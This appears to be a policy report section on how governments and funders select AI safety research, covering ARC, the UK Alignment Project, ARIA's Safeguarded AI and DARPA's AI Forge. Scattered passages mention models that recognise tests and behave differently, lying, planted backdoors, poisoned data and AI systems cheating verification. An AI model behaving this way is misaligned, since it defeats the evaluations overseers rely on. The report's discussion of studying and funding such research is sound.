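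A better score in this contest does not make any existing AI system safer. ARC has to hope that methods for random networks will lead to methods for trained networks, and then for very large ones. ARC's executive director estimates in *Returning to ARC* that the organisation has about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its staff's work obsolete. An official could trust every score on the leaderboard and still put that chance at 1 per cent, because the scores do not measure it.

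### Scored, attacked or argued

| Research | How an outsider can judge it | What the judgement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing a known failure in current models | Score it on several benchmarks, some of them secret | Whether the gain lasts, and whether the model recognised the tests |
| Finding planted backdoors or hidden behaviours | Score it against the known answers | Whether natural faults look similar |
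| Defending a model against jailbreaks | Pay people to attack it | Whether a better attack exists |
| Keeping an untrustworthy system under control | Let people and other models play the untrustworthy system | Whether a more capable system would find another way out |
| Strategies for eliciting latent knowledge | Look for counterexamples | Whether the counterexamples are realistic |
| Whether today's methods will work on much stronger systems | Weigh the arguments | Most of the question |

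Research can be scored when someone knows the right answer, results arrive within days or weeks, and the failure being studied already occurs in systems that people can test. A funder can use these scores to drop weak projects if the teams face several tests and cannot see all of them.

Before relying on a defence or control method, an official should ask how many people attacked it, for how long, what access they had, and whether they knew how it worked. A defence that stopped every attack during a $10,000 effort faced a much easier test than one that failed once during a $1 million effort.

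Much of conceptual alignment research can only be argued about for now, including Dai's question of whether AI systems will be competent at philosophy. A counterexample can expose a bad argument, but the rival schools share no scale for ranking the arguments that remain. Research can move from argument to scoring, as ARC's two contests show, but ARC took four years to get from judging proposals about an imaginary diamond to measuring errors on a random network.

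Many projects need more than one kind of judgement. In the earlier example of a model trained to be honest, the fall in its rate of lying can be scored. Other researchers can try to refute the claim that the model is also honest when it does not detect a test, by building tests that it mistakes for real use. The claim that the same training will keep a far more capable system honest still rests on argument. An official who funds the project because the rate of lying fell should not record that result as evidence for the claim about more capable systems.

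## How do governments choose AI safety research now?

Officials in Britain and the United States already choose between AI safety projects that a computer could score and projects that people can only argue about. To make these choices, Britain's AI Security Institute relies on expert panels, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Britain's version of DARPA, relies on its programme directors. In the United States, DARPA and the NSF run AI Forge, which publishes a list of problems and has universities pitch projects to a governing council.

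### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute assessed each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped those applicants improve their plans, budgets and "theory of change", or account of how the work would lead to safer AI. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 won grants.

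Most of the choosing therefore happened before anyone had written a full proposal. The first cut removed about 87 per cent of the applicants, and the second removed 41 per cent of the rest. If the early assessments and the projects' final values both followed a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.2, roughly the generous estimate for NIH reviewers, the best of 800 projects would have had about a 30 per cent chance of reaching the shortlist. With a correlation of 0.5, its chance would have been about 70 per cent. The institute can't learn which correlation is closer to the truth by following the 60 winners.

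Aschenbrenner estimated in 2023 that there were about 300 alignment researchers, so many of the applicants were probably new to the field. The institute wanted newcomers, and the winners include mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists. The shortlisting stage may have helped newcomers who had good ideas but did not know how to present them to an AI safety panel. But it also gave the institute's staff a chance to shape the proposals before the reviewers saw them, and some applicants will have learned to describe their existing research in the institute's terms.

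The institute describes three of the winning projects, and no single expert could easily judge them all. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to act as little as possible on goals of its own, which should reduce the risk of deception. The system also tracks the source and reliability of its information. Testers could measure how often it mistakes an opinion for a fact, but it is still disputed whether its design would keep a much more capable system honest.

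The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems. One of their topics is memory. A developer can make an AI system forget something, which an employer cannot do to an employee, so some arrangements that would fail with people might work with AI. Other economists can check the mathematics, but reviewers also have to judge whether real AI systems will behave enough like the agents in the models, and economists have no special advantage there.

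At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's settings during training. It should make the result of training easier to predict, and they hope it will help developers steer models towards safer behaviour. They will also examine whether a change to the model's design can speed up training and improve performance. If the design change works but the optimiser does not help with steering, a safety fund will have paid for more capable AI, which is the harm Wentworth expected from public funding. To guard against this, a reviewer could ask for separate results on safety and performance.

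### AI companies as funders

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the £27 million that the coalition had raised by the time it announced the awards. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also members of the coalition. The institute says its reviewers and moderation board chose the projects, and it describes no role for the companies in the selection.

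A company can influence a field without voting on grants. Researchers who hope for more money have a reason not to embarrass their funders, and those who receive free credits for a company's models will tend to study those models. AI companies want methods that make their products safer to sell, but they have less reason to want evidence that they should delay a product. But a safety method does little good if no company adopts it, so the companies' involvement may help the results spread.

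The shared fund provides some protection, because public officials and outside reviewers stand between the companies and the researchers. Bergemann and Morris aim to give both policymakers and developers better tools for governing AI, and a company spending the money alone might not have funded that work. The protection would be weaker if the fund came to depend on one company. OpenAI contributed nearly half of the £12 million that the coalition added to its original sum, so its departure would noticeably affect any later round.

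A later round is uncertain. When the UK AI Security Institute announced the 60 awards, it said that applications for the next round would open that summer. By August 2026 it was saying on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that applications were closed and a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, although it expected to run other academic grant programmes. The Treasury announced its extra £120 million for the institute after that, so the plans may have changed again.

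Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the website. It describes the £27 million as money awarded, but the announcement described it as the total available. If all of it went to the 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000. Winners can also receive computing time and regular advice from a researcher on the institute's alignment team. The adviser might notice early that a project is failing, as a DARPA programme manager would, but the institute does not describe any power to end the grant.

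### Grants for risks to society

The institute used a much broader idea of safety for its Systemic AI Safety Grants, which support research on protecting the services and infrastructure where people use AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports over 300 applications. More than 150 outside reviewers cut these to 82 in a process run by two of Britain's public research funders. An expert panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, assessed the 82 for merit and potential impact. The institute then chose 20 to receive grants of up to £200,000 each.

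Under this procedure, officials made the final decision after experts advised them. Unless the institute publishes the panel's assessments, outsiders cannot tell whether it chose the projects the panel rated highest or, as ARPA-E's directors often did, chose some rated lower. Officials had a legitimate reason to depart from a ranking, because following a ranking of individual projects could have produced ten on healthcare and none on transport.

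The winning projects cover a wide range of subjects. A University of Nottingham researcher planned a way to investigate AI incidents and learn from them. Others studied AI training for union members, AI agents in judicial decisions, disinformation during security incidents, and models that can work out where a photograph was taken. An Oxford team that included the philosopher Ruth Chang worked on how AI should handle hard choices. These projects have no common test. Assessors could count how often a model locates a photograph correctly, but the value of a procedure for investigating AI incidents may not become clear until a serious one happens.

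The 20 grants could cost at most £4 million, less than OpenAI alone gave to the Alignment Project. They also show that much of the selection happens when a programme is defined, before any reviewer starts work. A study of union training, however good, would probably fail the Alignment Project's relevance test, and a theorem about deceptive agents might do badly in a programme about hospitals and railways. Because the same institute ran both programmes, it could support both kinds of research without deciding which was the real AI safety research.

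### Safeguarded AI changes course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme shows how quickly a single official can abandon a plan. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, wanted people to be able to check AI systems' work with mathematics instead of trusting the systems. One part of the programme, TA1, builds the tools for this. In another part, TA2, ARIA planned to fund a machine-learning team to develop specialised AI systems that would use the tools. By November 2025 ARIA had stopped selecting that team, shortly before applications closed.

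Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, had also exceeded his expectations. He now thought general-purpose models would soon gain many of the abilities he had wanted the team to develop. He told two colleagues he would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed on a call.

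Dalrymple had changed his mind about what the team would add, not about the quality of the applicants. Suppose the team needed 30 months to build its systems, and AI companies would otherwise have produced equivalent ones in 48. The public money would buy an 18-month head start. If the companies now had a 60 per cent chance of doing so within 24 months, the expected head start would fall to about seven months for the same price. A peer-review panel might never have done this calculation, because reviewers usually compare proposals with one another and are seldom asked whether someone else will soon do the work anyway.

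Dalrymple's evidence was a short but consistent trend across four or five models. It concerned what AI systems could do, but ARIA also needs access to those systems, and a company may restrict its best model, raise the price or change how the model behaves. ARIA gave up some control over one part of its plan to avoid paying for duplicate work. The applicants had probably put weeks of work into their bids, but the alternative was to let them finish bids that he expected to reject.

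The revised programme prioritises the tools. Dalrymple originally aimed TA1 at software that controls physical systems. He now wants it to help people verify many kinds of software and hardware, and check the work of groups of AI agents. He also expects AI systems to carry out longer research projects by themselves, and wants people to be able to oversee that research. His leading idea for a demonstration is a firewall, mathematically proven to be secure, that would protect connections between sites such as power stations and water works. He chose information technology partly because results come faster there.

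A proof can rule out faults that ordinary tests miss. A programmer might test a date function on 1,000 examples and still miss a fault that appears only on 29 February. A proof covers every date, and a small trusted program can check each step of the proof. This makes it much harder for an AI system that wrote the function to get a good result by cheating. But the proof shows only that the function meets its written specification. If the specification omits leap years, the function could pass and still be wrong.

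ARIA was also about to get a new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who had led a DARPA programme called HACMS. Dalrymple credits HACMS with showing that software verified in this way can be made meaningfully secure. Fisher is better placed than most agency heads to notice if the firewall project is going badly, although someone who has built a career on a method may also be slow to abandon it.

ARIA intends to publish the tools freely, and Dalrymple expects AI companies to train their next models on the problems that come with them. Better models would then make the tools more useful. He calls this a win for both sides. Someone who worries mainly about how fast AI is improving could see it as a public safety programme supplying training material for more capable systems. Which view is right depends on whether skill at writing proofs makes oversight easier by more than it makes the systems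 harder to oversee, and neither Dalrymple nor his critics have measured this.

### AI Forge

DARPA chose the problems for AI Forge before it looked for researchers. In January 2026 it held a workshop with eight leading AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies, and other officials. The participants agreed on the problems that became the 15 challenges in the *AI Forge* report of June 2026. The challenges fall into three "thrusts" of five each: interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. DARPA then asked American universities what they could contribute and received nearly 130 responses.

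In DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), programme manager Matthew Marge said that companies have the largest models and computers while universities do deep, foundational research. He wants projects that neither could easily do alone. DARPA offers the companies access to academic talent, credibility in national security and a part in shaping how people will verify future AI systems. The companies therefore influence AI Forge through the choice of problems, whereas in the Alignment Project they contribute money.

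GovSignals, which runs the programme's online platform, describes the procedure in its guide *About AI Forge*. A university submits an abstract of up to five pages about one challenge. Riverside Research, which administers the process, sends the abstract to the Governing Council. The council invites some teams to present their proposals at a Pitch Day and chooses the winners. Riverside Research then negotiates a contract with each winning university. The winning teams work for 12 months and demonstrate their results to the council.

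Each of the 129 participating universities may submit only one abstract per cycle. If a university sends several, only the first that meets the rules is evaluated. A university with ten strong AI groups therefore gets the same number of entries as one with a single group. This limit keeps the council's workload small and gives less famous universities a chance. It also leaves the first selection to university administrators, who must sign a letter endorsing the abstract. Few of them will know much about AI safety, and DARPA will not know which proposals they rejected.

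DARPA published the challenges on 1 June 2026, and GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* listed the programme's first cycle as closed by late August. This short schedule gave a large advantage to teams that already had a suitable project. Researchers can also benefit by relabelling work in progress, though the challenges are specific enough for a knowledgeable reviewer to catch some of them.

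Marge had told universities in a letter to expect projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more. The LessWrong post *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* reproduced the letter and welcomed the programme as a crucial step towards getting governments and armed forces to use alignment research. The first cycle capped projects at $1.5 million, excluding computing. The $40 million that the US government has linked to AI Forge would pay for 26 projects of that size, before any other costs. In its request for information, DARPA expected to make "several" awards a year.

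With 15 challenges and several awards, few challenges are likely to have two funded teams. The council will therefore have to compare unlike projects, such as one on poisoned training data and one on explaining a model's decisions. This is a small version of Weinberg's problem of choosing between unlike fields. When the council judges after a year whether a demonstration was impressive, it will usually have no rival project on the same challenge to compare it with.

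### How AI Forge expects to measure success

DARPA accepts in the report that current tests are not good enough. It argues that static benchmark results "do not credibly predict real-world performance", because the tests leave out the complexity of real operations and capable systems can learn to recognise them. DARPA presents this as a reason for new research and gives no data for it. But the claim is consistent with what Bean, Desai and their colleagues found about benchmarks, and with OpenAI and Apollo's experience of models that detected they were being tested.

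The last challenge in each thrust is about evaluating AI systems, and these challenges made up a fifth of the original list. One is to work out how people can assess scientific work by AI systems that know more than any human expert. DARPA wants better ways of combining expert opinions, AI systems that help with the assessment, and tests of whether those assessors are reliable. Another is to develop measures of robustness that hold up when attackers adapt and that an official could rely on when deciding whether to approve a system. DARPA also wants estimates of rare but catastrophic failures, since a good average score can hide them.

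The Governing Council therefore has to judge the demonstrations before the research on how to judge them has finished. A team that shows its method working on an existing benchmark offers a kind of evidence that DARPA distrusts. A live demonstration may be more persuasive, but the team will choose a case in which the method works. The council could reduce this problem by having outsiders choose some of the cases on the day.

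According to the report, DARPA will judge the programme by its new techniques and by whether it creates a lasting partnership with shared tools, common standards and credible benchmarks. None of these criteria has a numerical target, and almost any active group of universities and companies could claim to be a lasting partnership. The 1971 speech programme at least had a numerical target, so Harpy's critics could argue about what the target left out.

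DARPA planned to review the challenges every six months. By late November 2026, GovSignals was showing a second list with nine challenges instead of 15. The new list has a fourth thrust, AI assurance, which includes the problem of checking scientific results beyond human expertise. The page also calls the Commerce Department's AI centre by a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. DARPA had apparently announced no first-cycle awards by early December.

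The organisers therefore rewrote the questions before any team had delivered an answer. That may be sensible in a field that moves this quickly, and Dalrymple would probably approve. But a project lasts 12 months, so a team that starts under one list will present its results after about two revisions. The council will have to decide whether to judge the work by the challenge the team accepted or by the one that seems important by then. Losing teams can revise their ideas and enter again if those ideas fit the new list.

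### Few cuts after the award

| Programme | Who decides | Criteria | Entrants and awards | Cuts after award | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Expert reviewers and a moderation board | Relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, team capability | Over 800, then 101, then 60 | None described | Progress in alignment research, with no numerical target |
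| Systemic safety grants | The AI Security Institute, after advice from reviewers and a panel | Merit and potential impact | Over 300, then 82, then 20 | None described | Findings that help to protect services and infrastructure |
| Safeguarded AI's machine-learning team | The programme director, with the chief executive's agreement | What a dedicated team would add to general AI progress | No award | ARIA stopped before making one | Originally, AI systems that could use the programme's tools |
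| AI Forge | The Governing Council | Fit with a published challenge, and a credible team and plan | At most one abstract from each of 129 institutions; several awards a year expected | None described | A demonstration after 12 months, and shared tools and standards |

None of these programmes has said it will cut most of the projects it funds. The British panels rejected more than nine in ten applicants and then, as far as their announcements show, let every winner finish. That is normal for research grants, but it means funders do nearly all their selecting when they know least. ARIA's cut was different because it ended a whole line of work before any team had started.

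The Alignment Project could instead have spent its £27 million in three stages of £9 million, giving £50,000 each to 180 projects, another £200,000 each to the best 45 and another £750,000 each to the best 12. The 12 finalists would each receive £1 million in total, the current maximum, and three times as many ideas would get a trial. However, after perhaps six months on £50,000, the Stanford team could show how its optimiser performs on a small model, while Bergemann and Morris might have only a draft of their theory. The first cut would favour the work that is easiest to show, unless the reviewers were good at comparing such different kinds of evidence.

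There is little evidence yet of what the programmes have achieved. The institute announced its grants when the research was about to begin, and its figures cover applications, reviewers and awards. ARIA has published a new direction for Safeguarded AI but no results from the firewall. In August 2026, GovSignals counted no active projects or published outcomes for AI Forge. The systemic safety grants should be the easiest to assess soon, since the institute expected their findings within 12 months. An assessor would need to look for a hospital, regulator or company that changed what it did because of the grants.

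### Do national-security aims change which problems are chosen?

DARPA justifies AI Forge by arguing that companies neglect some problems because solving them will not soon make money. Armed forces may need AI systems that act faster than people can supervise, work with old equipment and keep functioning under attack. Much of this research would also be useful to civilians. A hospital that buys a model trained on internet text needs to know whether someone has tampered with that text, and a bank faces attackers who keep probing its systems for weaknesses.

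The military aims matter more when safety conflicts with the mission. One of the original challenges concerned systems that keep learning from new data after their release. An enemy could slowly corrupt such a system by feeding it false data. In its report, DARPA says the benefits of this kind of learning outweigh the risks and asks researchers to make it secure. A civilian funder could have first asked whether hospitals or power companies should use such systems at all, but AI Forge had already settled that question before teams could argue against using them.

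The same researchers may also have to ask different questions. Yale and MIT, where Bergemann and Morris work, both take part in AI Forge. One challenge on the original list asked for incentives that resist manipulation. To fit it, the two economists might have had to turn their work on incentives into a study of how a group of AI agents can keep cooperating after an enemy has taken over some of them. Much of the mathematics could be the same, but their interest in how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences would be harder to include.

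Security rules also limit who can do the research. AI Forge accepts entries only from American universities and military academies, and a project's leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. LawZero, one of the winners featured by the AI Security Institute, could not lead an entry. Universities in the programme must usually release their results under permissive open-source licences, so researchers elsewhere should be able to use them.

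None of the 15 challenges concerns operators who lose their skills when machines take over, or disinformation that provokes disorder, although the systemic safety grants support work on both. National-security aims may not have kept these problems out, because they are social as well as technical and the White House had already chosen the programme's three areas. A civilian agency that wanted results outsiders could check might also have chosen some of the same problems as the programme, since Dalrymple had no military mission and still arrived at a firewall.

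The second AI Forge list also reflects the armed forces' needs, at least in its wording. The questions introducing three of its four thrusts mention a mission, and the one on control is about how people can keep authority over AI agents as the mission's objectives change. A system that does exactly what its commander wants would be a success by that standard, but people who fear that a government could misuse obedient AI would consider it part of the danger and would have to look for funding elsewhere.
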